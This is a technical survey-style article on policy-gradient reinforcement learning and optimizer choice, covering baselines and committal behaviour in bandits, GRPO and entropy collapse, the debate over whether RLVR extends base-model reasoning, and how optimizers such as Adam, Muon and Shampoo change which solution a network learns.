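Some experimental evidence, though thin, suggests that capacity helps. Lazić and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, first with a policy whose logits were linear in a fixed set of features and then with a small neural network. One of their algorithms, which follows the plain policy gradient until the policy has changed by a set amount, oscillated with the linear policy and tended to do better with the network. They suggest that the extra capacity may have removed some bad regions of the objective's landscape. However, they used one easy task with five runs per setting, and every algorithm performed near-optimally even with the linear policy.

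The softmax plateau is different because it arises at the network's output. The gradient on the weights is the gradient on the logits passed back through the layers, so a correct answer with a tiny probability sends back a tiny signal, however many layers there are. An experiment by Lazić and colleagues shows the likely effect on learning. An agent looks at a handwritten digit, guesses which one it is, and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. Its policy network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The agent learned much more slowly when it followed the gradient of expected reward than when it was trained on substitute objectives that are convex in the logits. One of these objectives reduces to the usual loss for image classification when the reward estimates are perfect.

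The formulas suggest a reason. If the network gives the correct digit probability $p$, the gradient of expected reward on that digit's logit is $p(1-p)$, while the gradient of the usual classification loss has size $1-p$. An image with $p = 0.001$ therefore gets about 1/250 the weight of one with $p = 0.5$ under expected reward, but about twice its weight under the classification loss. All the networks in this experiment used Adam, which doesn't remove the imbalance because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch, after the other images have already outweighed the confidently wrong ones.

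The same arithmetic applies to a language model that solves some problems half the time and others once in a thousand attempts. GRPO partly corrects the imbalance by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a large group, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the signal on a hard problem shrinks like $\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. A problem with $p = 0.001$ gets about 16 times less weight than one with $p = 0.5$, instead of 250 times less.

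## Second explanation of stuck agents: they stop collecting the experience they need

In practice, an agent has to estimate the gradient from actions chosen by the policy it is trying to improve. According to the second explanation, this dependence causes many failures that look like local optima. The policy comes to strongly favor a mediocre action, the agent stops trying the alternatives, and so it never collects the data that would correct the policy. This can happen even if the objective has an uphill path from every policy to the best one.

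### Committing to the worse of two arms

Suppose a bandit has two arms that always give rewards of 1.0 and 0.7, and the agent learns by natural gradient with one logit per arm. If the agent uses the exact gradient, each step adds every arm's reward to its logit. The better arm's logit grows by 0.3 more than the other's at each step, so the agent eventually chooses the better arm wherever the logits start.

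An agent that samples draws one arm $a$ and changes only that arm's logit:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\,\frac{r_a - b}{\pi(a)}.$$

Dividing by $\pi(a)$ compensates for how rarely the agent draws some arms. Averaged over draws, the update has the same effect on the policy as the exact update for any baseline $b$.

Let the step size be 1 and the baseline 0, with both arms equally likely at the start. If the agent draws the worse arm first, that arm's logit rises by $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ and its probability increases from 0.50 to 0.80. The agent will probably draw it again, which would raise its probability to 0.91. The table shows an agent that has drawn only the worse arm so far, with a baseline of 0 and with one halfway between the two rewards.

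| Draw | Probability of the worse arm, baseline 0 | Chance that every draw so far was the worse arm | Probability of the worse arm, baseline 0.85 | Chance that every draw so far was the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.003 |

With a baseline of 0, the chance of trying the better arm soon starts to halve with each draw. These chances add up to a finite total, so the agent may never try that arm, however long it trains. About 33% of runs never do. By the same calculation, about 41% never try the worse arm, so in roughly three out of four runs, the agent never tries both arms.

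With a baseline of 0.85, drawing the worse arm lowers its logit by $0.15/0.5 = 0.3$, because 0.7 is below the baseline. Drawing the better arm raises its logit by the same amount, so both draws move the policy toward the better arm.

### Why variance does not explain the effect

Researchers usually subtract a baseline to make the gradient estimate less noisy. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) separated this benefit from the baseline's other effects. The variance of the estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline, with a minimum at $b^*$. The baselines $b^* + \epsilon$ and $b^* - \epsilon$ therefore produce equally noisy estimates, so any difference between the two in what the agent learns must have another cause.

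Chung and colleagues used a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a starting policy that chose the arms with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. They ran the sampled natural gradient 15 times with each baseline. With $\epsilon = 1/2$ added to $b^*$, the least noisy baseline, every run reached the best arm. With the same amount subtracted, policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the arm with a reward of 0.7. They call this committal behaviour. Some runs with $b^*$ unchanged also failed to reach the best arm.

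They also proved that, on this bandit, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a worse arm with positive probability, while a noisier baseline between the best and second-best rewards leads to the best arm with probability 1. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, the second arm's reward, and then each draw of that arm makes the agent more likely to choose it again.

Larger steps make an agent more likely to commit to one action. Chung and colleagues ran a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. As they increased the step size, the share of 100 runs that settled on the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% to 22%.

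The usual baseline is the policy's current expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that this works well because the baseline approaches an arm's reward as the policy concentrates on that arm, so the push towards it fades. With this baseline and suitably shrinking steps, the sampled natural gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1, even though the variance of its updates remains unbounded. PPO's return-predicting network and GRPO's group average both approximate this baseline, so these commonly used algorithms have some protection against the failure in the table. A network that predicts returns too low would weaken that protection.

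### Fast learning can cost certainty

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures how quickly an algorithm commits to an arm. Suppose the agent draws the same arm forever. If the total probability of the other arms shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$ after $t$ draws, the algorithm's committal rate on that arm is $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the sum of $1/t^\alpha$ over all $t$ is finite, so the agent has a positive chance of never drawing another arm. An algorithm can therefore guarantee reaching the best arm only if its committal rate on every worse arm is at most 1.

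The plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, because its update contains the factor $1 - \pi(a)$, which shrinks as the policy becomes confident. In the two-arm example with no baseline, the chance that a plain policy gradient has drawn only the worse arm is about 11% after 10 draws and 2% after 100, and it keeps falling towards zero. For the natural gradient, the chance stays near 33%.

Mei and colleagues compared three methods on bandits with positive, noise-free rewards and no baseline:

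| Method | With the exact gradient | With sampled actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax policy gradient | Reaches the best arm, with a shortfall of order $1/t$ | Reaches the best arm |
| Natural gradient | Reaches the best arm exponentially fast | Can settle on a worse arm |
| Gradient divided by its own length | Reaches the best arm exponentially fast | Can settle on a worse arm |

The method in the last row takes steps of fixed size. Such steps crossed a softmax plateau quickly when the gradient was exact, but they lack the shrinking factor that slows the agent's commitment to an action when it estimates the gradient from samples. Adam rescales gradients by their typical size, so it may also weaken this slowing effect, although the theorem does not cover Adam.

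Mei and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds for any algorithm that commits equally fast to the best arm and to at least one worse arm. Such an algorithm cannot both be certain of reaching the best arm and have some chance of converging faster than $1/t$. They suggest that this is why PPO and similar methods, which build on the natural gradient, give such different results with different random seeds. Running several copies and keeping the best one helps. If each run fails with probability 0.4, five independent runs all fail about 1% of the time.

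A later result strengthens the case for the plain gradient. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, on a bandit with noisy rewards, plain policy gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided no two arms have the same average reward. But this guarantee holds only in the limit, and convergence can take a very long time. Chung and colleagues found that plain policy gradient with a negative baseline could still stay near a bad policy for an entire run.

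### Sparse and deceptive rewards

Rewards are sparse when most episodes earn nothing. In the earlier task, which requires 20 correct choices in a row, an agent that guesses needs about a million episodes to see its first reward. Until then its gradient estimate is zero, although the exact gradient is tiny and points toward higher reward.

Rewards are deceptive when the ones that are easy to find lead the agent away from the best one. Chung and colleagues built such a task on a 10 × 10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room. The two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room contains a goal worth 1, which is still the best choice after discounting. The agent must pass through a room with a less valuable goal to reach it.

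The experiment used the exact value of every action the agent tried, so the randomness came only from which states and actions it sampled. The baseline still affected what the agent learned. With baselines above the minimum-variance one, agents tended to get more reward and kept more varied policies, though they had not fully converged on the best policy by the end. With a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance one, the agent got stuck on a policy that never reached a goal within the time limit. Such a low baseline makes almost any action look better than expected, so the agent reinforces whatever it did first, including wandering.

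Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search is a classic response to deception. It rewards behaviour for differing from earlier behaviour instead of for approaching the goal. In a maze where the direct route towards the exit leads to a dead end, novelty search explores other routes because returning to the dead end is no longer new behaviour.

### When every answer gets the same reward

A good baseline prevents the agent from reinforcing a mediocre answer, but it cannot provide evidence of a better one. In GRPO, for example, a group of equally wrong answers gives no reward gradient, because each answer's reward equals the group's average.

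If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 8 attempts contains a success is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. The model would need about 125 such groups, on average, before learning anything from the problem. The next table gives the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
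| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47% |

When a group of 8 contains one success, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A hard problem therefore affects training rarely but strongly.

Larger groups make a success more likely, but they don't always solve the problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that even the exact gradient for a prompt is small if the model's answers to it earn nearly equal rewards. For a prompt $x$ and answers of length $L$, the bound is

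$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(x) \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $J(x)$ is the expected reward on the prompt, $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers, and $\gamma(x)$, which is not a discount factor, measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. The gradient is close to zero when all the answers are equally bad, even if they differ greatly from each other.

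Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts where rewards were low and almost identical across the model's outputs. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a passage. Before reinforcement learning, the model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs scored badly. Reinforcement learning changed the reward on such prompts much less than on others, and its results relative to supervised training were worse on datasets where these prompts were common.

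Either a flat objective or poor sampling could produce this pattern. To separate the two causes, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example. They then gave a reward of 1 for a single correct label and −1 for every other label. For some examples, they chose a correct label to which the model had learned to give low probability. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients and Adam failed to achieve a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. Better sampling could not have helped, because the gradient was already exact.

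Both explanations apply to these hard prompts, because the objective is nearly flat there and an agent's samples show even less than the small slope that exists. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone achieved a training reward of 0.10, and supervised training followed by reinforcement learning achieved 0.54. Raising the learning rate lowered the reward to between 0.01 and 0.05. A supervised phase with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps was enough to reach 96% of the final reward that the full supervised phase gave.

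### What an entropy bonus changes

A policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over actions:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

The policy's entropy $H$ is 1.39 with four equally likely actions and 0.17 with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Many developers add a bonus of $\tau H$ to the reward so that the policy does not become deterministic too soon. The bonus also changes which policy is best. In the two-arm example with $\tau = 0.1$, the best policy chooses the better arm only 95% of the time, so developers often reduce $\tau$ during training.

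Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, showed that an entropy bonus can help even without sampling, although its benefit is usually attributed to more exploration. They used a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser reward in another, and they calculated the gradient exactly. About 25% of the random starting policies ended at the lesser reward without the bonus, but none did when they added the bonus and gradually removed it.

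They then examined the return around a policy that had settled on the lesser reward. The return was very flat there, and none of the small random changes they tried raised it. When they included the bonus, many did. Along the straight line in parameter space from this policy to a good one, the return fell before it rose. Making the policies more random removed this dip, and in some cases the return then rose steadily along the line.

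These runs do not contradict the proofs that softmax tables eventually reach the best policy. The proofs assume that episodes start in every state and that training time is unlimited, whereas this agent always started in the same corner and trained for a finite number of steps.

The effect varied between tasks. Ahmed and colleagues found that on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker, the more random policies ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of the least random one and could be trained with a learning rate ten times as large. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, all the policies ended with similar rewards, and extra randomness barely changed the shape of the objective. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

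Another weakness of the bonus for language models is that it rewards spreading probability over all possible texts, most of which are nonsense. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues found that the training reward fell from 0.10 to 0.08 with a small bonus and to 0.01 with the largest they tried.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy during training, after which the model gives nearly the same answer each time. GRPO groups then contain only right answers or only wrong ones, so the reward gradient disappears.

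*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the reinforcement of correct answers. The model samples its most common correct method most often, so that method gets most of the reinforcement. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare one 2% of the time, and each method has its own logit. Both earn a reward of 1, but the gradient on the common method's logit is 15 times as large. The rare method first gains some probability from wrong answers, then loses it to the common method. This doesn't reduce the model's reward on this problem, but the model may lose a method it needs for a harder one.

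Lowering the probability of wrong answers has a different effect, because it passes their probability on to other answers that the model already considers plausible. Xu and colleagues therefore gave this kind of learning more weight. With rewards of 1 and −1, their advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta^2}} + R\,\mathbb{1}[r_i < 0], \qquad R = -1,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a constant that limits the size of the first term. In a group with only wrong answers the first term is zero, but each answer still gets −1, so the group produces a gradient. That gradient moves the model away from the wrong answers it sampled without indicating which answer is right. Xu and colleagues report better accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, along with more problems solved when the model gets many attempts.

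### Can RLVR go beyond the base model?

If a language model learns only from answers it samples, RLVR might be unable to teach it anything that the base model (the model before RLVR) could not already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods have this limit. They measure what a model can do by pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

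They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

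A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. RLVR raises A to 95% and lowers B to zero. The average success rate of a single attempt rises from about 10% to 48%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

A model given enough attempts will guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is nearly impossible. They also found that the base models already assigned substantial probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training on a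 stronger model's answers did extend what a model could solve.

The opposing view is that RLVR can take a model further if the model is trained on problems in the right order. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this claim in its title. A plausible mechanism is that easier problems teach the model the separate ideas that a hard problem combines. Suppose a problem requires two ideas, and the base model finds each of them once in 100 attempts, independently. It then solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 8 attempts almost never contains a success, and even 1,024 attempts have only about a 10% chance of containing one. If easier problems teach the model to find each idea half the time, it will solve the hard problem in a quarter of its attempts.

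The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is within the base model's reach by the pass@$k$ measure, but it is of little use to someone who gets one answer and cannot check it. The narrowing at high $k$ is a stronger finding because it means training removed solutions the model had. But the results of Xu and colleagues suggest that weighting right and wrong answers differently can reduce that loss, so it may not be a limit of reinforcement learning itself. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might extend what models can do.

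### Telling missing experience from a trap in the objective

The best tests change what the agent samples and leave the objective $J$ alone. A fixed baseline has no effect on the exact gradient, so if a higher baseline frees the agent, it was not stuck at a local optimum of $J$. Similarly, if several runs start from identical weights but use different random seeds and end at different policies, sampling made the difference, though some of those policies may still be local optima.

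An experimenter can also make the agent try neglected actions and weight each result to correct for how often those actions were forced. Chung and colleagues proved that on a bandit, with this correction, the natural gradient reaches the best arm with any bounded baseline, as long as the chance of drawing each arm shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. In the two-arm example, even a few forced draws of the better arm would show that it gives more reward.

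The same test gives a different result in the earlier game, where an agent without memory earns 1 for LL, 0.6 for RR and nothing for a mixture. When the policy is near "always R", forcing L in 5% of moves produces LL in about one episode in 400. The agent sees the better reward, but mixed episodes are far more common and earn nothing, so a correctly weighted gradient still points back to R. More data of this kind would not change that, because the agent is at a local optimum.

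Starting episodes closer to the reward is a less clean test because it not only gives the agent new experience but also changes $J$, which averages over starting states. Supervised training on a few good answers has a similar drawback because it moves the parameters, which could fix either kind of failure.

When a language model keeps failing a problem, an experimenter can hold the weights fixed and sample many more answers. If the success rate is 1 in 1,000, a batch of 4,096 answers will contain at least one success about 98% of the time. A success means that a gradient towards the solution exists and small groups of answers were usually missing it. If none succeeds, the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,400, and even an exact gradient would be very small.

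## The claim that the optimizer selects which policy is learned

An agent that avoids both kinds of trap may still learn any of many policies, because different policies often earn the same return. On one view, the optimizer helps determine which one it learns. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for this view in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They argue that researchers should judge optimizers by the kind of solution they lead to as well as by their speed, and should design new ones to reach particular kinds of solution.

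The loss of a neural network has many minima, and researchers once feared that training would get stuck in bad ones. Large networks turned out to train well, and according to Pascanu and colleagues, this success led the field to think of training as a convex problem, in which every optimizer reaches the same lowest point and optimizers differ only in speed. But early in training, a network can still move between the basins around different minima, and different optimizers take different paths. As a result, two networks may reach an equally low loss but learn different things.

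Pascanu and colleagues also distinguish the functions a network can represent from those that training can reach. The network's architecture and size determine what it can represent, while the optimizer, the data and other training choices limit which of those functions training can reach. For example, a recurrent network might be able to represent a useful algorithm that gradient training never finds, because the gradient vanishes.

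### Two weights and one training example

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. The model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, starts with both weights at zero, and must output 5 on the input $(2, 1)$. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fit this example perfectly. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = (2w_1 + w_2 - 5)\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Gradient descent always changes the weights in the ratio 2 to 1, so it stops at $(2, 1)$. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it changes both weights by the same amount at every step and reaches $(5/3, 5/3)$.

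| Method | Final weights | Output on $(2, 1)$ | Output on $(1, -1.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $(2, 1)$ | 5 | 0.5 |
| Sign descent | $(5/3, 5/3)$ | 5 | −0.83 |

Suppose an agent acts when the output is positive. On the new input $(1, -1.5)$, it acts if it was trained with gradient descent and does nothing if it was trained with sign descent. The training example contains no information about this input, so neither choice is a mistake. The loss here is convex, so it has no separate basins, but optimizers can still reach different solutions when more than one fits the data.

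*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) uses sign descent as a proxy for Adam on problems of this kind. The paper proves that the error goes to zero if the step sizes shrink towards zero but their sum is infinite. With constant steps, the weights would keep jumping back and forth across the solution. In this example, Adam's running averages don't change where the weights end up. The two gradient entries always have the ratio 2 to 1, and Adam divides each by its own typical size, so the weights stay equal. Ideal Muon ends at $(2, 1)$, like gradient descent, because the weights form a single row, and for a single row Muon only rescales the gradient to a fixed length.

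Of all the weights that fit the example, $(2, 1)$ has the smallest Euclidean length and $(5/3, 5/3)$ has the smallest maximum entry. SGD's step and Adam's simplified step are the steepest way downhill under these same two measures of size, respectively. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends this pattern to neural network classifiers. A classifier's margin is the gap by which it gets its least certain training example right, relative to the size of its weights. Gradient descent tends to maximise the margin with size measured by Euclidean length, Adam with size measured by the largest weight, and Muon with a measure that depends on how strongly each weight matrix can amplify its input. The theorems for Adam and Muon assume that the learning rate decays and that scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a power of that constant.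 The theorem for Adam also omits the small constant $\varepsilon$ from the denominator of Adam's step.

In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) vary the strength of Adam's rescaling continuously by dividing the averaged gradient by $(\hat v + \varepsilon)^p$, where $p = 0$ resembles SGD with momentum and $p = 1/2$ resembles Adam. In the two-weight example, the final weights are proportional to $(2^{1-2p}, 1)$, and the output on the new input changes from positive to negative at $p \approx 0.21$. The learning rate only affects how quickly the model reaches these weights.

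Zhang and colleagues found a similar division when they compared neural networks at the same training loss. The learning rate then made little difference, but $p$ still affected how training distributed updates among the parameters. In an image classifier, a larger $p$ reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones, and it changed which images were hardest.

The optimizer affects the final weights only when the training objective has more than one minimum. A second training example with an input in a different direction would determine both weights, so both methods would reach the same answer. Adding a small penalty on the squared weights to the loss would also leave a single minimum, close to $(2, 1)$, which sign descent with shrinking steps would eventually reach too.

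### Designing an optimizer for the solution

Pascanu and colleagues give two examples of how an optimizer might produce a desired property. One concerns networks that learn several tasks in sequence, which often lose their ability on earlier ones. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that ordinary gradient updates contribute to this forgetting. A gradient measures the effect of changing each weight while the others stay fixed. If either of two weights could correct an error alone, gradient descent may change both and overshoot. They argue that the resulting corrections make a network's internal representation use more dimensions than the task needs, which leaves less room for later tasks.

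Unlike Adam, Shampoo accounts for some of the interactions between weights. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three tasks in sequence, each a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with the pixels in a different fixed order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, tuning each separately and giving all three the same starting weights in each of ten trials. After the third task, the Shampoo networks had the lowest average error across all three tasks. Their representations also had a lower effective rank, meaning they used fewer dimensions.

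In another experiment, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on, without seeing earlier digits again. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. Using Shampoo instead reduced both the forgetting and the overlap between the network's representations of different digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference.

Their other example is sparsity, where most weights are near zero and engineers can delete them with little loss of accuracy. An earlier method called Powerpropagation achieves this by replacing each weight with a power of a new parameter. Pascanu and colleagues propose leaving the network unchanged and multiplying each gradient entry by $|\theta|^\beta$, with $\beta > 0$, so that small weights barely move. In the two-weight example with $\beta = 1$, small steps from $(0.01, 0.01)$ lead to about $(2.42, 0.16)$. This solution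 relies almost entirely on one weight, and its output on the new input is 2.19. Training becomes slower and harder to tune, but they consider that acceptable in exchange for a useful property. They also report that Powerpropagation works much worse with ordinary Adam, presumably because Adam scales the small gradients back up.

None of these examples involves reinforcement learning. Both experiments use small image classifiers, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to proposals for new methods. Forgetting is relevant to agents because their data also changes during training, though experimenters don't set the schedule.

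Pascanu and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that designers could get the same effects by changing how the network represents its weights, as Powerpropagation does. They accept this, but point out that developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model usually cannot change its architecture, although they can choose the optimizer. The second is that a system should learn useful properties from data instead of having researchers build them in. They reply that every training recipe already has biases, so researchers might as well understand them and use them deliberately.

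### When several policies earn the same return

The same kind of choice exists in reinforcement learning. Suppose a bandit has three arms, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Any policy that never chooses C gets the maximum return, however it divides its choices between A and B. The policy has one logit per arm and starts with probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.7 for C.

With exact gradients and small steps, plain gradient ascent raises A's logit more than B's because A starts out more likely. When C's probability has fallen to 1%, the policy chooses A about 92% of the time and B about 7%. Sign descent raises both logits equally, so A stays twice as likely as B, and at the same point their probabilities are 66% and 33%. Both policies have a return of 0.99, but if B later became the only arm that gave a reward, the policy learned with sign descent would adapt more easily.

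*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) proves that a simple actor-critic algorithm has some tendency to keep using several good actions. The actor updates each action's logit by adding a small multiple of the critic's estimate for that action. When every state-action pair has its own logit, this update follows the natural gradient.

The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states, and it assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. The policy's logits are also linear, and it starts by choosing all actions equally often. At least one optimal policy must be able to get from every state to every other. The agent learns from one continuous run with no resets and no added exploration. The highest-entropy optimal policy, $\bar\pi$, chooses evenly among the best actions in each state. With high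 probability, every policy $\pi_i$ during training satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) \le \ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and the KL divergence measures how far $\pi_i$ is from $\bar\pi$.

This bound is finite, so the probability of each of the best actions stays above zero. But the bound is loose. With two equally good actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 101, which still allows one action to have a probability of about $10^{-88}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guarantee also requires on the order of $1/\epsilon^{16}$ interactions to bring the return within $\epsilon$ of the best.

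Natural gradient updates estimated from samples can make a policy settle on the worse arm, as in the earlier two-arm bandit. Hu and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on many interactions before each small change to the policy. Their theorem therefore applies to a complete algorithm, including its sampling and step sizes, and does not compare SGD with Adam.

### What a controller does from a new starting point

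*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that train from some starting states and later have to start from others. The agent is a controller that tries to bring the state of a linear system to zero. The state is a list of numbers, and the control at each step is a matrix $K$ times the state. The cost is the sum of the squares of the state's numbers, added up over the starting state and the $H$ steps that follow, with no penalty for the control. Training starts with $K = 0$ and uses exact gradients. The controller is powerful enough to bring any state to zero in one step.

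If the starting states used in training do not cover all directions, infinitely many controllers minimize the training objective. They all bring the system to zero immediately from those states, but they behave differently from other states. Razin and colleagues proved that a controller trained by gradient descent learns only about the directions the system visits during training. For example, if the system stays still without control, a controller trained from a starting state in one direction does nothing in any other direction.

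In the smallest interesting case, the state has two entries and the uncontrolled system swaps them at every step. Training always starts at $(1, 0)$, which the system moves to $(0, 1)$ and back again. Let $a$ be the fraction of the first movement that remains when the controller acts, and $b$ the fraction of the movement back. With $H = 2$, the training cost is

$$J = 1 + a^2 + a^2b^2.$$

Every controller with $a = 0$ achieves the lowest cost, 1, whatever $b$ is. For a controller that starts from $(0, 1)$ after training, however, the best $b$ is 0. Both fractions are 1 before training. The table shows what each method achieves.

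| Method | $a$ after training | $b$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent, very small steps | 0 | about 0.75 |
| Sign descent | 0 | 0 |

Razin and colleagues use the learning rate of 1/4 for this case. All three controllers have the same training cost but perform differently from the new start, and here even the learning rate affects performance. Sign descent does so well partly because $a$ and $b$ each depend on a single entry of $K$. In a system whose movements depend on combinations of entries, it might not have this advantage.

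More exploration during training also helps. With a horizon of 18 steps and the learning rate that Razin and colleagues prescribe for that horizon, gradient descent reduces $b$ to 0.1, because the uncontrolled system visits $(0, 1)$ many times. For randomly generated systems, they prove that the first training step improves behaviour from new starts on average. The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, only about 0.002% with ten state entries and $H = 2$ at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. They also observed improvement from new starts in experiments with nonlinear systems and neural-network controllers.

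In the swapping system, the smallest controller would do nothing at $(0, 1)$ and leave $b = 1$. Gradient descent does not learn this controller, although it reached the smallest solution in the two-weight example. Razin and colleagues prove their theorems for plain gradient descent, varying the system and its starting states but not the optimizer.

### Two ways to compute a Q-learning gradient

Q-learning trains an estimate $Q(s,a)$ to match a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The loss is the squared difference between them. The residual-gradient method accounts for how a parameter change affects both the estimate and the target. The more common semi-gradient method treats the target as fixed.

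*Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the choice between semi-gradient and residual-gradient methods can change the learned policy. The model has two parameters, one for each action, and trains on two transitions that each have a reward of −0.1. Two settings of the parameters give zero loss, but they favour different actions. Near one of them, raising the second action's parameter by 1 raises its estimate by 0.1 and its target by 0.145. The semi-gradient method raises the parameter again to move the estimate towards the target, but the target rises faster, so the model moves away from that solution. The residual-gradient method accounts for the change in the target and can settle there.

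Yin and colleagues trained the model with the residual gradient for 25,000 steps, and it settled at this solution. They then switched to the semi-gradient, and the model moved to the other solution, which changed the agent's preferred action. The same switch also changed the policy learned by a network with 100 hidden neurons.

In the two-parameter example, leaving the first solution was an improvement because that solution gave an action a positive value even though every reward was negative. With a different pair of transitions, the semi-gradient method moves away from the other solution instead. This result concerns the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than the optimizer, because the two methods compute different gradients from the same data and Yin and colleagues applied both with ordinary descent steps.

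### Optimizers and learned functions in supervised learning

More direct comparisons of optimizers come from supervised learning. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained networks to predict how much the prices of S&P 500 stocks would fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned each combination separately, and trained it with 13 random seeds. They then compared the networks on 564,795 observations held out from training.

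Of 66 comparisons between average errors, 59 showed no statistically significant difference. This doesn't prove that the errors were equal, but when Cortesi and colleagues tested for equality within a tolerance of 0.01, on errors of about 0.58, 45 of the 66 pairs passed. Networks with similar errors had still learned different functions. Among LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, those trained with Adam relied more on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave considerable weight to the middle of the 100-day history.

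These differences also affected decisions. Cortesi and colleagues used two of the simplest networks to choose portfolios. The two strategies had almost the same return relative to risk, with Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411, but one replaced 16.3% of its holdings each day and the other 10.5%. The test period included training data, so the results are weak evidence of future profits, but they show that strategies with similar scores can behave differently.

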